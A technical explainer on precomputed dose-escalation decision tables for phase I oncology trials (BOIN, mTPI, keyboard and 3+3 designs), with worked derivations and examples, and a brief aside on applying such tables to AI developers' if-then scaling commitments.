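# Precomputed escalation tables: BOIN, mTPI and keyboard designs, and their use for AI scaling commitments

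## How a dose-escalation trial decides, and what a decision table contains

A precomputed escalation table is a small grid of decisions that statisticians work out before a clinical trial begins. For each number of patients treated at a dose, and each number of them who had a serious side effect, the table gives one of three decisions: raise the dose, keep it, or lower it. These tables come from cancer medicine, where researchers use them to run phase I trials, the first studies of a new drug in people. The best known come from the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), the modified toxicity probability interval design (mTPI) and the keyboard design.

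### What a phase I trial looks for

To find a dose, the investigators in a phase I cancer trial fix a set of dose levels in advance, often five or six. They usually start at the lowest, which they expect to be safe based on animal data or the drug's earlier use in other diseases. They give that dose to a cohort, a small group of typically three patients, and wait to see who has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), a side effect that the protocol defines as severe enough to count against the dose. They use the results to choose the dose for the next cohort, and repeat the cycle until they have treated all the planned patients or find that even the lowest dose is too toxic.

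Many protocols count as a DLT any event of grade 3 or higher on a standard scale from the US National Cancer Institute, which runs from grade 1 (mild) to grade 5 (death). The definition varies by trial. In *A Phase I study of pazopanib in combination with gemcitabine*, which tested two cancer drugs together in people with advanced solid tumours, DLTs included a platelet count below 25,000, most grade 3 reactions outside the blood (but not fatigue) and a treatment delay of more than three weeks. The investigators counted events in the first cycle of treatment. Each patient is recorded as having had a DLT or not, so the evidence at a dose consists of n, the number of patients evaluated there, and x, the number of those patients who had a DLT.

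The trial aims for a particular DLT probability, the target toxicity rate, written φ. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, a guide for practitioners, puts the usual range at about 20% to 33%. According to *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, the target is above zero because a dose of a cell-killing cancer drug that causes no toxicity probably does nothing to the tumour either, so clinicians treat toxicity as a stand-in for effect. The December 2021 *Determination Letter* on BOIN from FDA, the US drug regulator, describes the goal as the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the dose whose DLT probability is closest to the target. With φ = 0.30, about three patients in ten would have a DLT at that dose.

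Raising the dose too fast injures patients, while raising it too slowly does less visible harm by keeping them on doses too weak to help. The drug may also go forward at too low a dose. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* notes that a dose below the true MTD can lead to a failed phase II or phase III trial, and a useful drug may be lost as a result. If the chosen dose is too high, phase II exposes many more people to it.

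The choice is hard because a few patients provide little information about a dose's true toxicity rate. *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design* (Yuan, Hess and colleagues, 2016) gives two examples. If 1 patient in 6 has a DLT, the observed rate of 17% looks comfortable, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 64%. If 3 in 6 have one, the rate of 50% looks alarming, but the interval runs from 12% to 88%. The two intervals overlap from 12% to 64%. With so little data, a decision rule can't sort doses reliably and can only determine which mistakes will be rarer.

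All the designs below assume that the probability of a DLT rises with dose. The FDA letter warns that this assumption may fail when a trial combines drugs.

### Three families of design, and the 3+3 rule

Statisticians group the designs by how much modelling they involve. A rule-based design follows fixed rules and uses no statistical model. A model-based design fits a curve of toxicity against dose and refits it to all the data before each decision. The best known is the continual reassessment method (CRM), published in 1990. Model-assisted designs fall between the two. They use a simple probability model at each dose, but only to compute a decision table in advance, so nobody has to fit a model during the trial.

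The standard rule-based design is 3+3. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces it to the proceedings of a clinical pharmacology course held in Brussels in 1972. Many versions exist. The one that Yuan and colleagues used in their simulations goes like this:

- Treat three patients at the lowest dose.
- If none of the three has a DLT, treat the next three at the next dose up.
- If one of the three has a DLT, treat three more at the same dose. If the total is still 1 in 6, go up.
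- If two or more patients have a DLT, whether among three or among six, the dose exceeds the MTD. Go down one level and treat three more patients there, unless six have already had that dose, in which case declare it the MTD.
- If two or more DLTs occur at the lowest dose, end the trial without an MTD.

In a stricter version, two DLTs among the first three patients at any dose simply stop the trial.

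This recipe doesn't specify a target φ, but its counts imply one, which *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* puts at about 0.2. At a dose with a true DLT probability of 0.20, the chance of 0 DLTs in 3 patients is 0.512, and the chance of 1 in 3 followed by 0 in 3 is 0.197, so the trial escalates about 71% of the time. At 0.10, it escalates 91% of the time. Suppose the first three doses have true DLT probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the investigators want the third. The trial must escalate past both lower doses to reach it, which happens with probability 0.91 × 0.71, or about 64%. In more than a third of such trials, no patient would receive the third dose.

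The recipe also doesn't specify a decision when 4 or 5 patients are evaluable, which happens whenever someone drops out before the observation period ends. Yet clinicians still use it. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, reviewed trials published from 2020 to 2022 and found 3+3 in about 74% of those that escalated doses, down from 88% in an earlier review. Yuan and colleagues attribute its popularity to transparency, since a physician can read every rule before the first patient enrols and object to any that looks wrong. Many clinicians see the CRM as a black box by comparison. Its decision after 1 DLT in 3 patients can depend on results at other doses, so a small grid of x and n can't list its decisions in advance.

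Model-assisted designs are meant to keep the readable rules without the poor performance. *Comparative review of novel model-assisted designs* applies the term to mTPI, BOIN and the keyboard design.

### How to read a decision table

BOIN is the easiest of these designs to read. The investigators divide x by n and compare the result with two fixed numbers, the escalation boundary λe and the de-escalation boundary λd. For a target of 30%, the boundaries are 0.236 and 0.358, chosen to minimise the expected rate of wrong decisions under assumptions set before the trial. The dose goes up if x/n is at or below 0.236, goes down if it is at or above 0.358, and otherwise stays the same. Because x and n are whole numbers, the rule can be written as a table of counts. Yuan and colleagues print the table for every n from 1 to 18; these are the columns that a trial with cohorts of three uses first.

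| Patients evaluated at the current dose (n) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate if the number with a DLT (x) is at most | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay if x is | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| De-escalate if x is at least | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the column for three patients, zero DLTs give an observed rate of 0, so the next cohort gets a higher dose. One DLT gives a rate of 0.333, which lies between the boundaries, so the next cohort gets the same dose. Two DLTs give a rate of 0.667, so the next cohort gets a lower dose.

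With nine patients, 2 DLTs give a rate of 0.222, just under the lower boundary, so the table entry is "escalate". Four DLTs give 0.444, and the entry is "de-escalate". With twelve patients, 4 DLTs give 0.333, so the trial stays at the current dose. The decision depends on the number of patients as well as the number of DLTs, and the most common mistake in reading the table is to look along a row without checking the column.

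The counts n and x include all evaluable patients treated at the current dose, whichever cohort they came from, even if the trial left that dose and later returned to it. The table also works when a cohort is incomplete. With 1 DLT in 4 evaluable patients, the rate is 0.25 and the trial stays at the same dose. With 1 in 5, the rate is 0.20 and the trial moves to the next higher dose. The 3+3 design leaves investigators to decide for themselves in such cases.

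Every entry in the table applies at every dose level, except that "escalate" means stay at the highest dose and "de-escalate" means stay at the lowest (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*). A separate elimination rule removes a dose and all higher doses from the trial when that dose is very probably too toxic.

With three patients at a dose, the BOIN table gives the same decisions as 3+3. Both designs go up if none of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, treat three more at the same dose if one does, and come down if two or three do. Yuan and colleagues therefore describe 3+3 as nested within BOIN, though they limit the claim to a 30% target and cohorts of three. With six patients, both designs go up if one has a dose-limiting toxicity and come down if three do. If two do, a 3+3 trial abandons the dose as too toxic, whereas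 a BOIN trial treats more patients at that dose to find out whether it is.

The match also depends on the target. For φ = 0.25 the boundaries are 0.197 and 0.298, so 1 DLT in 3 patients is enough to lower the dose. The same holds at targets of 0.20 and 0.15. That entry might startle a clinician who has used 3+3 for years, but they can see it before the trial starts, which is the practical reason to have a table. Ji and Yang (2017), in *On the Interval-Based Dose-Finding Designs*, recommend that investigators check each entry in the table as well as average results from simulated trials, because an investigator has one trial to run and the individual decisions affect its patients.

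### From a count to a probability

Once BOIN's boundaries are computed, choosing whether to raise, keep or lower the dose takes only a division. BOIN's elimination rule, mTPI and the keyboard design all need a probability statement about the true DLT rate at a dose, which nobody observes. All three get it from the same Bayesian reasoning.

Call the true rate p. Before any patient has been treated, the designs take every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. This starting belief is the prior, and its technical name is the uniform or Beta(1,1) distribution. Now x of n patients have a DLT. If the true rate is p, the probability of that result is proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this expression and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. The outcome is the posterior, the updated belief about p, and it has a simple form:

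prior Beta(1, 1), with x DLTs in n patients → posterior Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x)

The first number in the brackets is the number of patients with a DLT plus one, and the second is the number without a DLT plus one. The posterior mean is (1 + x)/(2 + n), which is the DLT rate after adding two imaginary patients, one of whom had a DLT.

For 1 DLT in 3 patients, the posterior is Beta(2, 3), with density 12p(1 − p)². The density peaks at the observed rate, p = 1/3, but the imaginary patients raise the mean to 2/5. The probability that p is below t is 6t² − 8t³ + 3t⁴, which is 0.348 at t = 0.30. So the probability that the dose's DLT rate is above a 30% target is 0.652.

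After one DLT in three patients, both 3+3 and BOIN have the trial stay at the current dose, even though the probability that the dose is too toxic is 65%. A uniform prior puts 70% of its weight above 0.30 before anyone has taken the drug, so this result lowers the probability slightly. When the target is 30%, one DLT in three is the least informative result a first cohort can produce. The other results change the probability much more, to 24% after no DLTs, 92% after two and 99% after three.

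The same posterior also gives the probability that p lies in a particular range. Suppose the clinicians would accept any true rate from 0.25 to 0.35 as close enough to target; such a range is called an equivalence interval. After 1 in 3, the probability that p lies inside it is only 17.5%, with 26.2% below and 56.3% above. After 4 in 12, which is the same observed rate, the posterior is Beta(5, 9) and the probability inside the interval rises to about 29%. The additional patients have narrowed the curve without shifting it much, so the probability that p is above 0.30 is still 65%.

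Each dose has its own posterior, computed only from the patients treated at that dose. This discards information, because a run of DLTs at one dose is also evidence that the next dose up is toxic. Ji and Yang concede that independent priors are counterintuitive, but argue that moving one dose at a time recovers some of the lost information, because a trial is at a given dose only if the dose below looked tolerable or the dose above did not.

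### From intervals to tables

Defining the MTD by a range of acceptable rates goes back at least to 2002, when Ying Kuen Cheung and Rick Chappell used an "indifference interval" to study how sensitive the CRM is to its assumptions. In 2007 two groups published designs based on intervals. Yuan Ji and colleagues' toxicity probability interval design bases each dose decision on the posterior probabilities that the toxicity rate is too low, acceptable or too high. Anastasia Ivanova and colleagues' cumulative cohort design doesn't use a posterior, and instead compares the observed rate with the target plus or minus a margin. For a 30% target they recommended a margin of 0.10, so the dose stays the same when the observed rate is between 0.20 and 0.40.

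Later designs refined one approach or the other. In 2010, mTPI let clinicians set the acceptable range. BOIN, which Suyu Liu and Ying Yuan published in 2015, kept the direct comparison of the cumulative cohort design but drew the boundaries closer to the target. After 3 DLTs in 8 patients, a rate of 0.375, the cumulative cohort design keeps the dose and BOIN lowers it. mTPI-2 and the keyboard design, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat as equivalent, followed in 2017. mTPI-2 answered a complaint about particular entries in mTPI's table. With a 30% target, mTPI stays at a dose where 3 of 6 patients have had a DLT, and Ji and Yang accept that many safety boards would object.

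The designs' inventors wrote much of the literature, with Ji on the mTPI side and Yuan on the BOIN side, and their comparisons tend to favour their own methods. The FDA provided a useful outside check in a letter that found a revised form of BOIN fit for purpose in phase I trials, with equal prior weights on a dose being below, at or above the target. The FDA added that this did not mean other designs performed badly.

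Some AI developers have made similar promises, known as if-then commitments. If a model shows a specified capability, specified protections must be in place before work continues. A table settled in advance, with an entry for every count of bad outcomes, might make these promises easier to keep and to check, if AI development has the ordered doses, countable events and agreed target rate that such a table requires.

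## Computing a table with BOIN

Computing a BOIN table requires the target φ, two other toxicity rates and a few logarithms. Liu and Yuan (2013), in *Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials*, an early version of their 2015 paper, derive the boundaries by minimizing how often the table would send the next patients to the wrong dose. Investigators who knew the true DLT rate of every dose would never make that mistake, and Yuan and colleagues call such an imaginary trial an "oracle" design. Real investigators see only x and n, so they can make it. For example, a dose with a true rate of 40% has a 34% chance of producing at most one DLT in five patients, and the table for a 30% target would then send the next patients to a higher dose.

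### Three hypotheses and the rate of wrong decisions

The true DLT probability p could be anything between 0 and 1. To define a wrong decision, Liu and Yuan consider only three values of p, and each has one correct decision:

- p = φ. The dose is on target, and the trial should stay.
- p = φ1, the highest DLT probability that the investigators regard as too low. The trial should escalate.
- p = φ2, the lowest DLT probability that they regard as too high. The trial should de-escalate.

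By default φ1 is 0.6φ and φ2 is 1.4φ, so a 30% target gives 18% and 42%. Liu and Yuan compare choosing these values to planning the size of a trial, where a statistician picks the smallest effect worth detecting and recruits enough patients to detect it. They don't claim that the true rate is exactly 18%, 30% or 42%. Doses whose true rates are further from the target than φ1 or φ2 are easier to recognise, so errors there will be rarer.

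Now suppose the table escalates when x is at most a and de-escalates when x is at least b. Each hypothesis gets a prior probability, written π0 for φ, π1 for φ1 and π2 for φ2. The chance of a wrong decision is then

error = π0 × P(x ≤ a or x ≥ b, given p = φ) + π1 × P(x > a, given p = φ1) + π2 × P(x < b, given p = φ2)

Each probability on the right is a sum of binomial terms. For example, with six patients, a 30% target, equal priors of one third, and the BOIN entries a = 1 and b = 3, the trial stays at the current dose only when exactly two patients have a DLT. Staying is correct if p is 0.30, so the probability of error is 0.676. If p is 0.18, the trial errs when two or more patients have a DLT, with probability 0.296. If p is 0.42, it errs when two or fewer do, with probability 0.503. Because the priors are equal, the overall error probability is the average of the three, 0.491.

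Changing either entry raises the error. If the trial waits for a fourth DLT before de-escalating, the error rises to 52.6%. If it escalates only after zero DLTs, the error rises to 52.4%. The best possible table for six patients therefore gives the wrong decision 49% of the time under these hypotheses, compared with 67% for picking one of the three decisions at random. The lowest achievable error is 54% with three patients and 43% with twelve.

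### Solving for the boundaries

The error splits into a part that depends only on a and a part that depends only on b, so Liu and Yuan minimise each separately. Raising a from y − 1 to y makes the trial escalate after y DLTs instead of staying at the same dose. This adds an error if p = φ and removes one if p = φ1. With equal priors, the change is worth making as long as y DLTs are more probable at φ1 than at φ. As y grows, the probability of y DLTs at φ1 falls steadily relative to the probability at φ, so there is a single point at which to stop raising a.

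To find it, look at what each patient contributes. With a 30% target, a DLT is 0.30/0.18 = 1.67 times as probable at φ as at φ1. A patient without a DLT is 0.82/0.70 = 1.17 times as probable at φ1 as at φ. In logarithms these factors are 0.511 and 0.158, so it takes about 3.2 patients without a DLT to balance one patient with a DLT. The two hypotheses fit the data equally well when one patient in about 4.2 has had a DLT, which is a rate of 0.236. In general, with equal priors:

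λe = log[(1 − φ1)/(1 − φ)] / log[φ(1 − φ1)/(φ1(1 − φ))]

The same reasoning with φ2 in place of φ1 gives the de-escalation boundary:

λd = log[(1 − φ)/(1 − φ2)] / log[φ2(1 − φ)/(φ(1 − φ2))]

For φ = 0.30, φ1 = 0.18 and φ2 = 0.42, using natural logarithms:

λe = log(0.82/0.70) / log(0.246/0.126) = 0.15822 / 0.66905 = 0.2365

λd = log(0.70/0.58) / log(0.294/0.174) = 0.18805 / 0.52452 = 0.3585

Liu and Yuan give the second number as 0.358. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give it as 0.359 in *BOIN*, the paper that documents the design's R package. The difference can't change a decision until 39 patients have received a dose, because no fraction with a smaller denominator lies between the two numbers.

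Neither formula contains n, because doubling both the number of patients with a DLT and the number without one doubles the evidence on each side and does not change the balance. If the three hypotheses have equal priors at every dose, the formulas do not depend on the dose level either, so a trial can use the same two numbers from its first cohort to its last.

### From boundaries to cells

In the column for sample size n, the largest count that leads to escalation is n × λe rounded down, and the smallest count that leads to de-escalation is n × λd rounded up. The columns below use a 30% target and sample sizes that a trial with cohorts of three reaches only when a cohort is incomplete.

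| Patients evaluated (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n × 0.2365 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 1.66 | 1.89 | 2.37 |
| Escalate if x is at most | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| n × 0.3585 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1.43 | 1.79 | 2.51 | 2.87 | 3.59 |
| De-escalate if x is at least | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

With one, two or five patients, no DLT count keeps the trial at the same dose. After 1 DLT in 5 patients the dose goes up, and after 2 in 5 it comes down. The boundaries are 12 percentage points apart, but with five patients the observed rate moves in steps of 20 points, so it can go from below both boundaries to above both.

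Some entries are decided by a small margin. For three patients, n × λd is 1.076, so one DLT is just below the de-escalation boundary. One DLT in three patients has probability 0.441 if the true rate is 30% and 0.424 if it is 42%. When the 18% hypothesis is included, the posterior probabilities are 29.6% for "too low", 35.9% for "on target" and 34.5% for "too high", so the entry is "stay".

The FDA's statisticians checked this derivation when they reviewed BOIN, and asked for changes in three rounds of comments. Gao, Fernandes and Klein describe the corrected version in *Statistical Review and Evaluation*. In the corrected rule, a trial de-escalates only when x/n is above λd, whereas in the original it also de-escalates when the two are equal. A published *Erratum* to the 2015 paper contains the same kind of correction and describes it as not affecting the design's use. The observed rate x/n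 is a ratio of small whole numbers and will almost never equal λd, which is a ratio of logarithms.

Gao and colleagues also point out that many boundaries are optimal at any given n. With six patients, every λe from 1/6 up to just below 2/6 leads to the same decisions and so to the same error rate. The closed formula is distinctive because it gives an optimal value for every n at once. The lowest and highest doses needed separate analysis, since a trial can't go below the lowest or above the highest, but the same boundaries minimise the error there too.

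Few users do this arithmetic by hand. The get.boundary function in the R package takes the target, the number of cohorts and the cohort size, and returns the table. *Bayesian Optimal Interval (BOIN) Design for Phase I Clinical Trials*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, provides a web application that does the same, last updated in June 2026.

### Choosing φ1 and φ2

Clinicians set the target φ. The values of φ1 and φ2 are also clinical judgements, although many users will leave them at the defaults. Liu and Yuan consider values from 0.5φ to 0.7φ reasonable for φ1, and from 1.3φ to 1.5φ for φ2. With equal priors, λe always lies between φ1 and φ, and λd between φ and φ2, so moving φ1 or φ2 towards the target also moves the corresponding boundary closer to it.

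φ1 and φ2 need to be some distance from the target φ, because a phase I trial can't tell similar DLT rates apart. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a test at the 10% significance level with 15 patients at each of two doses has only 7% power to distinguish a DLT rate of 25% from one of 35%. If φ1 and φ2 are too close to φ, the range of observed rates that lead to "stay" almost disappears, and the trial changes dose in response to noise. A tighter standard would also mean little, because the target itself is often a rough guess.

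Investigators who worry most about overdosing can lower φ2 alone. Yuan and colleagues provide boundaries for φ2 = 1.2φ, which is outside the range that Liu and Yuan call reasonable. At a 30% target, this lowers λd from 0.358 to 0.330. Because one third lies between those two values, in a trial with cohorts of three the entries for 1 DLT in 3 patients, 2 in 6, 3 in 9 and 4 in 12 all switch from "stay" to "de-escalate". This leaves no "stay" entries at 3, 6 or 9 patients. If a dose has a true DLT rate of exactly 30%, the chance of de-escalating after its first three patients rises from 22% to 66%.

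Yuan and colleagues warn that the tighter boundary may lower both the correct selection rate (the share of simulated trials that choose the true MTD) and the number of patients who receive the MTD. Locating the MTD requires data from doses on both sides of it, and a trial that de-escalates early collects little data from the higher doses. They still recommend the tighter boundary to investigators who want less overdosing, but they doubt that most trials need it, because they find that the default already results in far fewer overdosed patients than mTPI.

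The target can also be chosen to meet a safety requirement. Suppose a regulator requires the dose to be lowered whenever the observed DLT rate exceeds 25%. With the default settings and a 25% target, λd is 0.298, which is too high. Yan and colleagues suggest setting the target to 0.21, which lowers λd to 0.250 and meets the requirement, but the trial then aims for a less toxic dose.

### When the priors are unequal

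Equal priors treat the current dose as equally likely to be too low, on target or too high. Investigators sometimes know more than that. If they assign different values to π0, π1 and π2, each boundary gains a term:

λe = {log[(1 − φ1)/(1 − φ)] + (1/n) log(π1/π0)} / log[φ(1 − φ1)/(φ1(1 − φ))]

λd = {log[(1 − φ)/(1 − φ2)] + (1/n) log(π0/π2)} / log[φ2(1 − φ)/(φ(1 − φ2))]

Because the new term is divided by n, its effect on the boundary shrinks as the number of patients grows. Multiplying through by n shows that the prior changes the number of DLTs needed for a decision by a fixed amount, however many patients there are.

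Li and Pan (2020), in *A phase I dose-finding design with incorporation of historical information and adaptive shrinking boundaries*, use this term to bring in results from earlier trials. Their main example is a children's cancer trial that follows an adult one. Investigators have good reason to expect the children's MTD near a particular level, because it correlates strongly with the adult MTD and they usually start children at 80% of the recommended adult dose. For the dose thought most likely to be the MTD, Li and Pan suggest a prior of perhaps 0.6 on "on target" and 0.2 on each alternative. With a 30% target, this lowers the escalation threshold by 1.6 DLTs and raises the de-escalation threshold by 2.1.

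| Patients evaluated at the current dose (n) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors: escalate if x is at most | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal priors: de-escalate if x is at least | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 60% prior on target: escalate if x is at most | never | never | 0 | 1 |
| 60% prior on target: de-escalate if x is at least | never | 5 | 6 | 7 |

With the 60% prior, the table entry after the first three patients is "stay" even if all three have DLTs. In that case, only the separate elimination rule would close the dose. A prior that sounds moderate when a clinician states it can outweigh the whole first cohort, so it is worth printing the table before agreeing to the prior.

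Gao and colleagues note that unequal priors can also push λe above λd, which makes the formulas unusable. A statistician then has to search numerically for the best permissible pair. This can happen with ordinary numbers. In Li and Pan's example of assigning priors across five doses, the second-lowest dose has a 60% chance of being too low and a 20% chance for each of the other hypotheses. With three patients and a 30% target, λe rises to 0.784 while λd stays at 0.358, so two DLTs in three patients would satisfy both the rule for escalating and the rule for de-escalating. λe stays above λd until 14 patients have received the dose.

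Li and Pan ask clinicians only for the probability that each dose is the MTD, so that they don't have to specify every prior. They set the odds of "too low" against "too high" at 10 to 1 for the lowest dose, 1 to 1 for the expected MTD and 1 to 10 for the highest dose, and interpolate the rest. In their simulations this helped when the earlier trial resembled the new one, but did harm when the historical information was weak. Liu and Yuan had tried simply raising the prior probability of "too high" with each dose level, and found no benefit. They suggest that the escalation rule already accounts for toxicity rising with dose.

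Li and Pan also propose adaptive BOIN, which moves φ1 and φ2 towards φ as n grows, so the boundaries narrow as more patients are treated at a dose. With the settings from their simulations and a 30% target, the boundaries at twelve patients are about 0.277 and 0.306. Three DLTs in twelve patients lead to escalation and four to de-escalation, where ordinary BOIN stays at the same dose in both cases. In their simulations, the two versions did about equally well in small trials, and the adaptive version did better only in moderately large ones.

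### Global BOIN and the cumulative cohort design

The design described so far is what Liu and Yuan call the local design, because it considers only three values of p. They also developed a global design that covers every possible value. Its three hypotheses are that p is at most φ1, between φ1 and φ2, or at least φ2. It treats all values within each range as equally likely and uses the boundaries that minimise the error averaged over all values.

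The global design has no closed formula, and its boundaries are wider than the local design's and change with n even when the priors are equal. For a 25% target with φ1 = 0.15 and φ2 = 0.35, the global table keeps the same dose after 5 DLTs in 12 patients, an observed rate of 42%, while the local table lowers the dose after 4. This happens because the global "too high" hypothesis spreads its weight evenly from 35% to 100%. Most of that range fits 5 DLTs in 12 badly, which lowers the average fit even though a rate of 40% would fit very well. mTPI has the same weakness because it also divides the probability of an interval by the interval's length.

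Liu and Yuan recommend the local design, which is simpler and did better in their simulations. The FDA assessed this version, and it is what people mean when they say BOIN without qualification.

The design most similar to BOIN is the cumulative cohort design. Its inventors chose its margins through a numerical search based on how the design behaves in large samples. Ji and Yang list the recommended margins as 0.09 for targets up to 25%, 0.10 for targets of 30% and 35%, 0.12 for 40%, and 0.13 for 45% and 50%. At a 30% target, BOIN's boundaries are only about 0.06 from the target on either side.

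Most of that difference disappears in a table of counts. For cohorts of three, a 30% target and up to twelve patients at a dose, the two designs differ in only one cell. After 2 DLTs in 9 patients, BOIN escalates and the cumulative cohort design stays at the same dose. Ji and Yang describe BOIN as an extension of the older design and call the two quite similar, which the tables support at these sample sizes. The designs differ more at other counts and with more patients.

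### What Liu and Yuan proved

Liu and Yuan prove that the local design with equal priors has a property they call long-memory coherence: the trial never escalates when the observed DLT rate at the current dose is above the target, and never de-escalates when it is below. Clinicians often add such a rule by hand, but BOIN satisfies it automatically because λe is always below φ and λd is always above it. Any interval design whose boundaries lie on either side of the target has the same property, including the cumulative cohort design, so coherence is not a reason to prefer BOIN to these other designs.

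The word "long-memory" distinguishes this definition from an older one by Ying Kuen Cheung, which considers only the latest cohort. BOIN doesn't meet the older definition. Suppose a dose has 1 DLT in 6 patients, so the trial escalates, but the next dose is too toxic and the trial returns to the first. If one of the next three patients has a DLT, the latest cohort's rate is 33%, above a 30% target. But the total is 2 in 9, or 22%, so BOIN escalates again. Liu and Yuan argue that clinicians should prefer to use the results from all the patients at a dose, since results from two or three patients vary too much to guide a decision.

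The other property is convergence. If exactly one dose has a true DLT rate between λe and λd, a trial that continued indefinitely would eventually settle on that dose. If several doses do, it would settle on one of them. If none does, but some doses are less toxic than the target and others more toxic, it would end up alternating between the doses on either side of the target.

Yuan and colleagues overstate the theorem when they summarise it as a guarantee that a large enough trial will find the true MTD. If the target toxicity rate is 30% and two doses have true rates of 25% and 31%, both rates lie between 0.236 and 0.358, and the trial may settle on the dose with the 25% rate even though the other is closer to the target. Few investigators would object to that. The more serious limit is that the theorem describes what happens as the number of patients grows indefinitely, while a typical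 phase I trial has about 30.

### In what sense the boundaries are optimal

The "optimal" in BOIN's name means minimising the error rate defined above for one decision, at one dose, with a given number of patients. Liu and Yuan don't optimise the trial as a whole. A method that did might keep treating patients at an uncertain dose to inform later decisions, or move faster when few patients remained. BOIN's calculation includes neither the benefit to later decisions nor the number of patients remaining. It also covers only the three chosen hypotheses, so changing φ1 or φ2 changes the optimum.

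The error rate also counts every mistake equally. If the true toxicity rate is 42%, staying at the dose and going up count as equally wrong, although going up is worse for the next patients. Liu and Yuan acknowledge that investigators may fear wrong escalation more than wrong de-escalation, and suggest giving each kind of error its own weight, but the standard tables don't do this.

Ji and Yang object to the claim that BOIN is optimal. In classical decision theory, a statistician assigns a loss to each combination of decision and true state, then chooses the decision with the smallest expected loss given the data. They say that mTPI follows this procedure, while BOIN minimises an "error" function modelled on the type I error of hypothesis testing. They call the step that produces λe and λd "ad-hoc".

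The likelihood-ratio interpretation resolves much of this. With equal priors, Liu and Yuan's boundaries are the points at which the data begin to favour φ1 or φ2 over φ. For a 30% target, BOIN finds which of three rates, 18%, 30% or 42%, makes the observed count most probable, and acts as if that rate were true. A classical analysis would recommend the same decision if p could take only those three values and the loss were 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. *A Unified Decision Framework for Phase I Dose-Finding Designs* (2021) similarly derives mTPI, BOIN and the CRM as decisions that minimise expected loss, and in its framework the designs differ mostly in their priors.

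So BOIN has a loss function, even if its inventors didn't present it that way. Ji and Yang's complaint applies more strongly to the assumptions than to the procedure. No clinician believes that a drug's toxicity must be 18%, 30% or 42%, and the likelihood ratio only has to pass 1 for the dose to change. If three patients have no DLTs, that result is only 1.6 times as likely at 18% toxicity as at 30%, and the next cohort gets a higher dose.

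## Computing a table from posterior intervals: mTPI, mTPI-2 and keyboard

BOIN's calculation uses three possible DLT rates, while mTPI's uses every rate from 0 to 1. mTPI divides this range into "too low", "acceptable" and "too high" intervals, and bases the decision on how much of the current dose's posterior probability falls in each. mTPI-2 and the keyboard design do the same with more, shorter intervals, because mTPI's three intervals produced some decisions that many clinicians would not accept.

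### The mTPI procedure

*A modified toxicity probability interval method for dose-finding trials* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2010) introduced mTPI to replace the group's 2007 design. The older design set the width of the middle interval by multiplying the uncertainty about a dose's toxicity by two weights. A statistician had to tune these weights before each trial, and different weights could give different results. mTPI removes the weights, and clinicians specify the equivalence interval directly.

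Ji and colleagues suggest setting the ends of the interval by asking clinicians for the lowest DLT rate at which they would be comfortable treating future patients without raising the dose, and the highest rate at which they would be comfortable without lowering it. For a 30% target, one physician might say 0.25 and 0.35, and another 0.20 and 0.40. The phase I trial reported in *Elranatamab in relapsed or refractory multiple myeloma* used mTPI with a 25% target and an interval from 0.20 to 0.30.

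A statistician then fills in the table by repeating four steps for every pair of x and n:

1. Take the posterior for the true DLT rate p, which is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x).
2. Find the posterior probability that p lies below, inside and above the equivalence interval.
3. Divide each probability by the length of its interval. The result is the unit probability mass (UPM).
4. Enter "escalate" if the interval below has the largest UPM, "stay" if the equivalence interval has it, and "de-escalate" if the interval above has it.

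mTPI divides each interval's probability by its length because the lengths differ widely. With a 30% target and an equivalence interval from 0.25 to 0.35, the uniform prior gives an untested dose a 25% chance of being too low, a 10% chance of being acceptable and a 65% chance of being too high. If the design simply chose the interval with the largest probability, the trial would lower the dose before treating anyone. It would also lower the dose after 4 DLTs in 12 patients, when the three probabilities are 21%, 29% and 50%. Dividing by length makes all three UPMs equal to 1 before any data arrive, so the first patients' results determine which is largest.

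A UPM is also easy to picture. It is the average height of the posterior curve over the interval.

### Three DLTs in six patients

Suppose that 3 of 6 patients have had a DLT. The posterior is Beta(4, 4), which is symmetric about its peak at 0.50. The probability that p is below t is 35t⁴ − 84t⁵ + 70t⁶ − 20t⁷, which is 0.0706 at t = 0.25 and 0.1998 at t = 0.35. Subtracting the value at an interval's lower end from the value at its upper end gives the interval's probability, which is then divided by the interval's length.

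| Interval for p | Decision | Posterior probability | Length | UPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | Escalate | 0.071 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | Stay | 0.129 | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| 0.35 to 1 | De-escalate | 0.800 | 0.65 | 1.23 |

The equivalence interval has the largest UPM, so the table entry is "stay". The next cohort therefore receives the same dose, even though half the patients treated at it so far have had a DLT and there is an 80% probability that its true DLT rate is above 35%. Given the same data, BOIN lowers the dose.

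Widening or narrowing the equivalence interval around the target does not change this entry. The UPMs for "stay" and "de-escalate" are 1.28 and 1.18 with an interval from 0.20 to 0.40, and 1.30 and 1.24 with an interval from 0.27 to 0.33, so "stay" has the higher UPM in both cases. Ji and colleagues present mTPI's robustness to the choice of interval as an advantage because nobody has to tune it, but here it means that clinicians who dislike the entry can't remove it by adjusting the width.

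### Why the short interval wins

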